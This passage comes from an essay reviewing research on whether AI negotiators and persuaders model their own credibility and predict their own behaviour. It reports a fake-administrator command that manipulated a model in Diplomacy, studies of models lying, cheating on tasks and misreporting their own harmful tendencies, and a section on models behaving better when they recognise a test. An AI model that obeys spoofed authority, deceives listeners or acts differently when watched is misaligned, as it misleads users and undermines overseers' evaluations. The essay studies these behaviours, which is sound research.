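More recent programs have played Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary language models a written description of the board, a private diary and a rating of every other player, from enemy to ally. The ratings record how a model regards the other players, not how it thinks they regard it, though it could write guesses about that in its diary.

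In one experiment, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Duffy and colleagues told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But the instructions already implied that Turkey had a bad reputation and specified which approach to use, so the model didn't have to work out either. A command from a fake administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these approaches and shifted ratings more than twice as far. The same small model played all six targets, and the command's success is better evidence of that model's weaknesses than of what persuasion requires.

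Good relationships may also be a disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. It beat another model, Kimi K2, by 3.1 points when nobody could talk, but by only 0.65 when they could, a difference that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to attack its allies, but this is only a guess, since the main benchmark had just 20 games per model.

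Other models from that period adapted poorly to negotiation. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, held fewer supply centers when it could negotiate, while DeepSeek-R1 did about as well either way. Over 98% of the models' messages matched their stated objectives, but the models often kept communicating in the same simple patterns after a betrayal. A player that tracked how others saw it would presumably change its approach after betraying someone. However, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models in the game focus more on who wins than on the negotiations, where a model's view of its own standing would be easiest to see.

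## Whether negotiators and persuaders must model their own credibility

A Diplomacy player who has just broken a promise will find it harder to get people to believe the next one. The same goes for anyone who can make a false claim as easily as a true one. If a woman selling her car would call the gearbox sound whether or not it was, the buyer learns nothing from hearing her say so. He should change his mind only to the extent that he thinks she would say something else if the gearbox were faulty. That depends on her perceived credibility, which is how likely he thinks she is to be truthful and competent.

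Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled how people gain and use credibility. In his model, one person has to decide whether to trust another without knowing her motives, and he can learn about them only from what she does. She becomes credible by repeatedly giving him accurate and valuable information. In some situations, it is then in her interest to "cash in" on her reputation.

### What one lie costs

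Suppose the seller regularly offers cars to the same dealer and tells him whether each gearbox is sound. Half of the gearboxes are sound, and he always finds out later whether she told the truth. At first he thinks it equally likely that she always tells the truth and that she does so only 60% of the time. After *n* true statements, the probability that she always tells the truth is therefore 1/(1 + 0.6ⁿ). A single lie reduces that probability to zero.

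| Her record | Chance that she is always honest | Chance that a gearbox is sound if she says so |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One true statement | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Two true statements | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Three true statements | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Any lie | 0 | 0.60 |

A dealer pays a seller 8,000 for a car if he is at least 90% sure that the gearbox is sound. Otherwise, she sells it elsewhere for 6,000. After she has made three true statements, he believes her enough to pay 8,000 on her word. If the next gearbox is faulty, she can make an extra 2,000 by lying. But he will never take her word again, which will cost her 2,000 on every sound car she brings him later, or 1,000 per car on average. If she would otherwise keep telling the truth, the lie pays only if she expects to bring him fewer than two more cars. After only two true statements, the lie would have failed because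 he would have been only 89% sure.

So she should estimate her credibility before deciding whether to lie. But she can do this without introspection, using the public record of what she said and what turned out to be true, together with a guess about the dealer's starting odds. The answer is 0.82 whether or not she is honest, and her accountant could calculate it just as well. She may need to predict what she will tell the dealer in later deals to judge what those deals are worth, but her present credibility doesn't depend on that prediction.

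The dealer in this example is a little naive, because he assumes a dishonest seller lies at random. A clever liar would tell the truth about cheap cars and save her lie for an expensive one. If the dealer expects a dishonest seller to tell the truth about cheap cars 95% of the time, three true statements about cheap cars raise the probability that this seller is honest only from 0.50 to 0.54. To estimate her credibility with him, she needs to know more about how he thinks, but she doesn't need to know more about herself.

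### How AI systems persuade people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests that the best AI persuaders succeed by means other than managing how listeners see them. If persuaders had to track their own credibility, we might expect the best ones to rely on managing it. The paper reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

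Each model received one of eight prompts. With a simple prompt to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people by 8.3 points. With a prompt to supply facts and evidence, they moved people by 10.6. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out the listener's views before arguing worked worse than the simple prompt. Giving the models personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

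None of the eight prompts told a model to manage its own image, so we can't tell from the study how much that would have added. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, given the conversation so far. They generated at least a dozen replies for each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Nobody designed this method to respond to a listener's doubts, but if a listener had begun to sound suspicious, it could have favored replies that work on suspicious people without storing any estimate of how much the listener trusted the speaker.

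A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public.

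The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The limits also changed the pace and length of the conversation, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

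AI also did better when money was at stake. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7. However, the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the listeners the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

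*Artificial Influence* (2023), an earlier analysis, says that AI might persuade better than people partly because AI systems don't have reputational concerns "the way that humans do". But the human persuaders in these experiments had little reputation to lose either, since they were talking to strangers. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The dealer punishes a lie because he finds out about it, and these listeners mostly didn't. The experiments therefore show that an agent can persuade strangers very well in a single conversation without a reputation to protect. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that has to face the same listener again.

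### When listeners have reason to distrust the speaker

Sobel's theory matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. A good argument can convince someone who distrusts its source if she can follow the reasoning or check the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested how much AI persuasion depends on content. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. The AI was substantially less persuasive when the researchers told it to avoid facts and arguments. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But the first experiment, which tested this warning, was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller drop.

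Telling people that the speaker is an AI also seems to have little effect on persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when a label attributed them to an AI. But people may rate an argument lower and still change their minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, labeled as the work of an expert AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the three conditions, although 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

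Studies of conspiracy beliefs also suggest that when people defer to AI, the reason isn't that it is AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that these dialogues work even when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI.

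Revealing a speaker's aim can have a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Only the information people received about the chatbot differed.

| What people saw | Average change in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying it was AI | 13.1 |
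| The same label, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label may have changed nothing because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without it, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to one. The fuller disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect, whereas Costello and colleagues' warning had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that the fuller disclosure quoted an instruction to hide the persuasive goal, so people learned that the chatbot was supposed to conceal something as well as persuade them, which is close to catching it in a lie. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of the quoted instruction from that of the rest of the disclosure, and their chatbot was also speaking for a campaign.

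A direct attack on the speaker's neutrality has a similar but smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken economic belief, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants who first saw a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. They also argued back more.

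People may not even recognize some disclosures as warnings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that labels modeled on those in online shops didn't seem to make shoppers aware of how an AI was steering them toward sponsored products.

A persuader can therefore lose a quarter to a half of its effect when listeners distrust it, so it has a reason to find out whether they do. But this knowledge is useful only if it helps the persuader choose a better approach. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about which disclosure people had seen. In the other experiment, ChatGPT could have detected that people were arguing back, but its instructions didn't mention the warning. Neither experiment tested whether information about the distrust would have made the chatbot more persuasive.

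### Changing beliefs without being believed

An agent can also change what others believe by arranging what they see, and may not need any credibility to do so. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The models had to give certain characters certain beliefs by moving objects and sending characters from room to room in a simple simulated world. For example, to make a man wrongly believe that a folder is in the kitchen, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Some tasks required giving one character a false belief about what another believed.

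Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to each of six models and divided the same tasks among 40 people. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to do better than the human participants. All the models did worse when they had to produce a false belief rather than a true one.

This is good evidence that a model can plan around other minds, but none of the goals concerned what anyone thought of the model. The characters always went where it sent them and believed what they saw. If they could refuse directions from someone who had misled them, the model would have to account for how much they still trusted it.

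### Negotiating with the same partners again

Repeated negotiation is a better test because an agent that loses the others' trust has to keep negotiating with them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated a series of projects. Each deal covered five issues and needed four votes. One agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but it had to give plausible reasons for its objections. After each project, the agents privately rated their trust in one another and carried these ratings into the next negotiation.

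The agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but this didn't significantly improve their agreements unless the researchers also told them how to use their ratings. With that guidance, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. So even when a language model accurately estimates someone's credibility, we can't assume that it will act on that estimate.

The ratings covered only how far each agent trusted the others, not how far they trusted it. An honest agent that drove a hard bargain could have used the missing information, since the others might easily take it for the saboteur. It could have roughly estimated how far they trusted it. In one of Sarker and colleagues' methods, an agent rates another by counting its positive and negative acts. Leaving out some adjustments, the rating is (positive + 1)/(positive + negative + 2). Three positive acts give a rating of 0.80,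 and one negative act then lowers it to 0.67. An agent using this formula is more forgiving than the dealer, who never trusts a known liar again. Everyone's proposals, votes and public reasons appear in the transcript, so an agent could apply the same formula to its own conduct. Like the seller, it could do this without introspection.

A better reputation doesn't always go with better deals, though. *PieArena* (2026) analyzed 3,270 negotiations between language-model agents that ended in deals benefiting both sides. An agent's share of the gains was about 1.9 percentage points higher when the gap between its lie rate and its partner's was one standard deviation larger. A one-standard-deviation rise in its relative reputation went with a share about 1.8 points lower. This doesn't show that a good reputation causes worse deals, because an agent may earn a better reputation by making large concessions.

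### How to test for a model of one's own credibility

An agent can behave credibly without representing its credibility. A model made truthful by training may build up an excellent record and never consult it. An agent can also adapt to signs of distrust without keeping a lasting estimate of its credibility. If the buyer writes "I don't believe you," a model may offer the service history because people in its training data did so. An agent that represents its credibility estimates how much the other party believes it, revises that estimate as evidence comes in, and uses it even before anyone voices a doubt. We can't infer from Cicero's weak persuasion which of these it lacked, because its messages may have failed for other reasons.

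Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving an agent false information about how its partner rates it. Suppose a language model sells cars to the dealer and can pay 300 for an independent inspection that he trusts. The researchers tell some copies of the model, chosen at random, that the dealer thinks there is a 90% chance they are always honest, and tell the other copies that he thinks the chance is 30%. They keep the sales record the same and have the dealer give no sign of his opinion. If the first figure were right, he would be 96% sure that a gearbox was sound when the model said so, so the model should skip the inspection. If the second were right, he would be only 72% sure, so the model should pay for the inspection and make 7,700 instead of 6,000.

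An agent that merely behaves credibly would do the same thing in both groups, and so would one that reacts only when its partner sounds suspicious. An agent that represents its credibility should pay for more inspections when it thinks the dealer distrusts it.

However, a language model might become more cautious just because it has read a low number. To rule this out, the researchers could give other copies the same 30% figure but say that it describes a different seller. They could also include claims that the dealer can check for himself, such as the mileage on the dashboard. A low rating gives the agent a reason to pay for a gearbox inspection, but not to prove the mileage. An agent that offers proof of everything is probably reacting to the tone of the information rather than working out what the dealer will believe.

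The false figures would also show whether the agent revises its estimate. An agent that wrongly thinks the dealer distrusts it may pay for every inspection and never discover that the dealer would have believed it without one. The dealer could therefore sometimes say that he had decided to buy before he saw the report. After hearing this several times, the agent should stop paying for inspections.

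Passing these tests would show that an agent used a reputation record, but not that it needed one. To test whether it did, the researchers could compare the profits of agents with and without accurate ratings over many deals, as for Cicero. If the agents without ratings did just as well, they might have inferred their standing from the record or not needed to know it. Hiding the record as well would help distinguish these explanations. Even if profits then fell, a script that calculated the dealer's trust and bought inspections when it was low might recover most of the loss.

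## Language models: reasoning about others' beliefs and knowledge of themselves

A script that calculates a dealer's trust doesn't have to represent anything else he believes, but language models can often work out what one character in a story thinks another believes. The evidence so far suggests that a model can be good at this without knowing much about itself. We might expect otherwise if, as Carruthers argues, people know their own minds by turning their mindreading on themselves.

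### A second-order question

Mara puts her car keys in a drawer while Tom watches. He goes outside, and she moves them to a shelf. He sees this through the window, but she doesn't notice him. Where does Mara think Tom thinks the keys are?

The correct answer is the drawer. Someone who tracks only where the keys are, or where Tom thinks they are, will say the shelf. The question is second-order even by the stricter way of counting.

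Mara and Tom are characters, and whoever answers the question plays no part in the story. Suppose instead that a language model is selling Mara's car and Tom asks it about the gearbox. To choose its reply, the model may need to work out whether Tom thinks the model wants to hide something. That question is also second-order, but it is about the model itself, and the evidence includes the model's own earlier messages. Most tests contain only questions about characters, so a model could get a perfect score without representing itself.

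Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, came a little closer to the second situation by having GPT-4o mini play the characters. In one scene, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when both people know that the handle is broken, and each knows that the other knows. The listener should therefore take this as a literal question about whether the window still opens. The model often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed. But GPT-4o mini is small and now old, and the speaker's beliefs were about the character the model was playing.

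### Scores on story questions

Early results looked impressive. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a well-known study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults on true-or-false statements about seven short stories. They count the answerer's own mental state as the first order, so they would call the question about Mara third-order. At that level, GPT-4 judged 95% of the statements correctly and people 93%. Across all levels, GPT-4 scored 89% and people 90%.

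Street and colleagues also say that GPT-4 beat adults at the sixth order, by 93% to 82%, but their test found no significant difference. The human scores also reflect majority answers. Each of the 29,259 people judged one statement, and the researchers counted a statement as correct if most people got it right. If 70% of people were right about every statement, the human score would be 100%. GPT-4 and the human group both did better on facts from the stories, so the belief statements were hard for some reason beyond remembering what happened.

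More recently, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such questions are easier than they look. Suppose Tom stands beside Mara as she moves the keys. "Where does Mara think Tom thinks the keys are?" still mentions two layers of belief, but one event settles both, and the answer is where the keys are. In the original story, Mara saw Tom watch her use the drawer, which settles what she thinks he believes, and she moved the keys, which settles what she believes herself. The paper calls the number of separate events that settle the layers a question's "effective order". It is one when Tom stands beside her and two when he watches secretly.

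The researchers checked 120 fourth-order questions from an existing benchmark, Hi-ToM, and found that only three had an effective order of four. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question about the story. They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event. The table shows how often four recent models answered correctly without special prompting. The question about Mara would be second-order here.

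| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |

People also did badly, with 33% correct overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders. This suggests that earlier tests overestimated people's ability as well as the models'. But this was a pilot with three stories that people couldn't reread, so it doesn't show that the models are better.

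The same researchers also improved the models' scores by separating reading the story from answering the question. A model translates the story once into a list of who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer. On 100 fifth-order questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 90% with this method and 50% with the best rival method. The lookup program has no self-model of any grade, so an agent can resolve nested beliefs without knowing anything about itself.

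Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, found similar evidence in a small network trained from scratch only on first-order questions about characters, objects and containers. With three containers to choose from, it answered between 56% and 79% of second-order questions correctly, depending on how complicated the scenes were, compared with 33% for guessing. The network may have done better than chance by answering an easier question that had the same answer, as in Hi-ToM. Even if it did reason about second-order beliefs, its training included nothing about itself.

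### Opponents that predict the model

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a game as an "employee" against an "employer". Each round, the employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player over 150 rounds.

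The researchers then tested which mathematical model best fitted each player's choices. A simple learner repeats choices that have earned rewards. A "fictitious" player tracks how often the employer inspects. An "influence" player also considers how its own choice will change what the employer does next. The influence model best fitted both people and GPT-5. It fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash only when they were instructed to predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors it earned more than people against every type of opponent.

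But a good fit doesn't show that a model reasons as an influence player would. With the added instructions, Gemini predicted the employer's moves correctly significantly less often than chance, yet influence play still fitted its choices best. Sohail and colleagues also simulated influence players fitted to GPT-5's choices. The simulated players switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%.

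In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested more directly whether a model knows what its opponent expects it to do. In their version of hide-and-seek, two players choose between two options at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were algorithms that calculated how likely the model was to choose each option, so the researchers could compare these probabilities with the model's guess at them.

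GPT-5.4 was bad at guessing its opponents' expectations. Over 216 decisions from recorded games, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always guessing 50%, which is roughly like being off by 16 percentage points instead of 11. The constant guess was hard to beat because the opponents' expectations usually stayed near 50%. Still, the model had a full list of its own past moves, which gave these opponents much of their information about it.

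When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what its opponent actually expected, the share of its choices that were the best available rose from 67% to 96% across 54 decisions. In the negotiations with a saboteur, by contrast, language models judged the others accurately but didn't act on their judgments. A simple rule could produce GPT-5.4's improvement, however, since a hider who knows where the seeker expects her can just go to the other place.

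The study also shows that a better game score is weak evidence that a model can tell what its opponents expect. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good choices raised its average result as a seeker against one opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match. A version trained on a longer answer format also played better, but its reports of what opponents expected were still less accurate than a constant guess.

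### What models say they would do

An agent that can't tell what others expect of it might still know what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by comparing models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior. In one of nine evaluations, a model answered exam questions and a user then disputed its correct answers. The researchers recorded how often the model gave in on each subject, such as law or physics, and asked it to predict these rates. Other evaluations covered ability, demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks, misusing tools and breaking a company's policies.

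The twelve model entries came from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behavior and 0 means they did not track it.

| What the predictor saw | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
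|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28, same question about AI agents in general |

Models predicted better when they had more information, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Averaging what the other models said about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35 with the behavior of the model in question, and averaging how the others had behaved gave 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. The people who explained their choice of stockings to Nisbett and Wilson seem to have similarly applied a theory of how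 shoppers choose to themselves.

First-person wording did change the answers. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when given only a description and by 9 points when given the exact items. They also rated their own abilities higher than those of AI agents in general. Von Hippel and Trivers might interpret this as a persuasive bias, but training a model to give reassuring answers could also produce it. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so this finding is more tentative than their main one.

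The strength of the main finding depends on how much there was for a model to know about itself. On the ability tests, models mostly did badly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so failing to find self-knowledge there is very weak evidence that models lack it. On the tests of breaking company policies, up to about 97% was specific to one model. But these were long interactions, and even the model with the "exact items" saw only how they began, so it might have known its own habits and still been unable to predict the outcome. The disputed exam answers are a fairer test, because the models differed a moderate amount and could see everything relevant. There, too, the model did no better predicting itself (0.37) than predicting AI agents in general (0.43).

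After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, self-predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behavior, which is a faint sign of self-knowledge. The correlation could also mean that models sometimes read the items well in ways that the average of the other models didn't capture. The larger models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller ones', but the uncertainty ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so scale might help somewhat. The study also couldn't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know what it would do from one that misreports it.

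### The case for introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence on the other side in *Looking Inward*. They asked models questions such as "If you had to complete this sentence, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The models did badly until the researchers trained them on thousands of examples of their own behavior. They also trained other models on the same examples, because if a model predicts itself only by learning from these examples, another capable model should predict it equally well.

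Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other model did. Llama correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers 36.6% of the time. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training, its predictions matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (35.4% against 21.7%), although they hadn't trained it on any predictions about the new behavior.

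Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out the answer it would give and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also removes most of the conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*. A model can work out a one-word reply on the spot, but no single calculation can show how often it gives in to pressure, because that depends on many conversations. Similarly, the woman selling her car can tell what price she would ask today by imagining the conversation, but this won't tell her how often she breaks promises.

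Binder and colleagues' own results support this distinction. They trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model might predict itself best without any special access, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They asked 21 openly available models which of two sentences was better English and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than we would expect from similarity alone. For example, they matched about as well with the probabilities of a nearly identical model,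 trained in the same way from a different random start.

This shows that Binder and colleagues' study lacked a control, but it doesn't refute their findings, since they also found little self-prediction before training. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so the evidence would be more convincing if Llama could still predict itself better than a near twin trained on the same examples could predict it.

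Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practiced, but the training also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their behavior before training.

### Playing against a copy

Sohail and colleagues told their human players that their opponent was another person. Researchers can vary what they tell a language model, saying that its opponent is a human, another AI or a copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates only with a copy might be predicting that the copy will make the same choice.

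But the model might also have been trained on text saying that copies should cooperate, or it might treat "a copy of you" as a friendly description. If it plays differently against humans than against AIs, it may only be applying a general view of how AIs play, much like the models that described themselves as typical AI agents.

Success in coordinating with a copy can also be misleading evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose two players win by naming the same city without communicating, and a model says "Paris" 80% of the time and "Tokyo" otherwise. Two copies will match 68% of the time without predicting anything. If each could tell that "Paris" was its usual answer and always chose it, they would match every time. Evidence of self-knowledge would therefore require a match rate above 68%. When Binder and colleagues tested whether their self-prediction training helped models coordinate with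 themselves, they found no clear improvement.

### Knowing that someone is testing

A model with "evaluation awareness" recognizes when it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. This is a real adjustment to an observer, and it can distort measurements of self-knowledge. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of ordinary conversations but only 2% of those it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Researchers testing it will measure a rate of 3.8%. If the model truthfully reports its rate in ordinary conversations as 20%, it will look badly wrong about itself.

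Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect whether models recognize the tests. Some of the larger models behaved almost perfectly on the long tasks, perhaps for this reason. But evaluation awareness wouldn't make the models' self-reports accurate, since they put harmful behavior about 19 points below even the measured rates. If models behave worse outside tests, the reports are further from the truth.

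A model can recognize a test without representing itself at all. Tests often have telltale features, such as an invented company or an obvious opportunity to misbehave, and the model could simply have learned to be careful when it encounters them. A toddler who avoids the disapproved remote control while an adult is looking may have learned a similar habit.

A language model might be able to predict that testers will restrict it for breaking a rule from a record of how testers have treated other AI systems. It would need to predict its own behavior if its best choice depended on what it would do later, for instance on whether it could keep up good behavior through a long test.

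A model doesn't usually need first-person representation either, because the conversation it is responding to is always its own. That link is fixed, like the pricing script's link to label 7. The model would need first-person representation to tell whether a memo saying that engineers will test "the copy on server 12" this week is about itself.

To find out whether a model merely reacts to signs of a test or considers how testers will judge it, researchers could keep the signs the same and change what the testers want. They could tell some copies of the model that the testers prefer cautious answers and others that they prefer bold ones. A model that is only careful out of habit would behave the same way in both groups. A model that follows the testers' preferences might be treating them as instructions, so the researchers should give the same information to further copies and add that the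 testers will never see the conversation. If the preferences affected those copies much less, the model would be responding to what the testers would think of its answers.

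## Self-descriptions that arise in simulated societies of language-model agents

When researchers ask a language model about itself, its answer usually has no effect on what it does later. But in a simulated society, agents write descriptions of themselves and read them again, so a description can affect what an agent does next. Several researchers have started with identical agents, let them talk, and found that they came to describe themselves differently. These results don't necessarily support Mead's theory that selves grow out of conversation, because agents that never talk to anyone can also come to differ, and some of the researchers instructed their agents to describe themselves.

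### How such a society runs

A language model carries no memory from one step to the next, so the simulation program has to save the model's output and put some of it into later prompts. One model can play every agent because the agents differ only in the text the program supplies.

The best-known early example is Smallville, a small town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated with 25 agents in *Generative Agents*. The researchers described each agent's job and relationships in a paragraph, which became its first memories. The program then added everything the agent did or noticed, including its conversations. This list soon grew too long for a prompt, so the program ranked memories by the sum of three scores: how recently the agent had used the memory, how important the model had rated it, and how closely it related to the current situation.

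The program started a "reflection" when the importance ratings of an agent's recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The model was given the agent's latest 100 memories and generated three questions, such as what an agent called Klaus Mueller was passionate about. The program then retrieved memories relevant to each question and prompted the model to draw inferences from them. One inference, that Klaus was dedicated to his research, became a new memory that later reflections could build on.

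Reflection affected Klaus's social choices. When a user asked whom he would spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, the neighbor he ran into most often, if he had no reflections. If he had reflections about his own interests and other people's, he chose Maria, who also did research. The sentence about his research was a self-model because it helped guide his behavior. But the researchers had already written a description of Klaus, so his case can't show how a self-description arises when nobody supplies one.

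### Identical agents that become different

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) gave ten agents the same Llama 2 model and no personality. The agents started at random places on an empty 50-by-50 grid and differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation and chose where to move.

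The researchers tracked the agents' movements, words and emotional tone, and gave them the Myers-Briggs test, which uses 93 questions to sort people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine of the ten agents tested as INFJ and the other as a different type. By the end, the agents fell into five types, with four ISTJs and three ENTJs. The agents had also invented caves and hidden treasure, and these inventions spread among agents that were close together.

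The personality test exaggerates the change because the agents started near the midpoint on three of its four scales, so a few different answers could give an agent a new type. Takata and colleagues also ran a control in which messages reached nobody. These isolated agents developed fewer types than agents that could talk, which suggests that messages added variety. But ENTJ was the most common type in every condition, including isolation, so something other than conversation must have moved the isolated agents away from where they started.

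Conversation may even make agents more alike. *OpenLife* (2026) followed a group of agents for several months. Their individual work became easier to tell apart, but they remained almost indistinguishable in conversation with one another. Conversation may still have caused the differences in their individual work, but we can't conclude that it did.

A single run also can't show whether a pattern would happen again, so Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same society of 50 agents ten times (*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*). Each agent had a written persona and could contact any other agent. In every run, most contacts lapsed and a few pairs lasted. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected from how sociable each agent was.

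Alisch and colleagues also gave twenty agents either the persona or the accumulated memories of one strongly authoritarian agent. Either change moved an agent's personality scores about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent's. What an agent writes down can therefore affect it about as much as the persona its designer wrote. However, the memories included everything the authoritarian agent had recorded, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of what that agent had written about itself.

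### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on it for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and varied their personality files, language models and operating rules separately. The agents couldn't edit their personality files.

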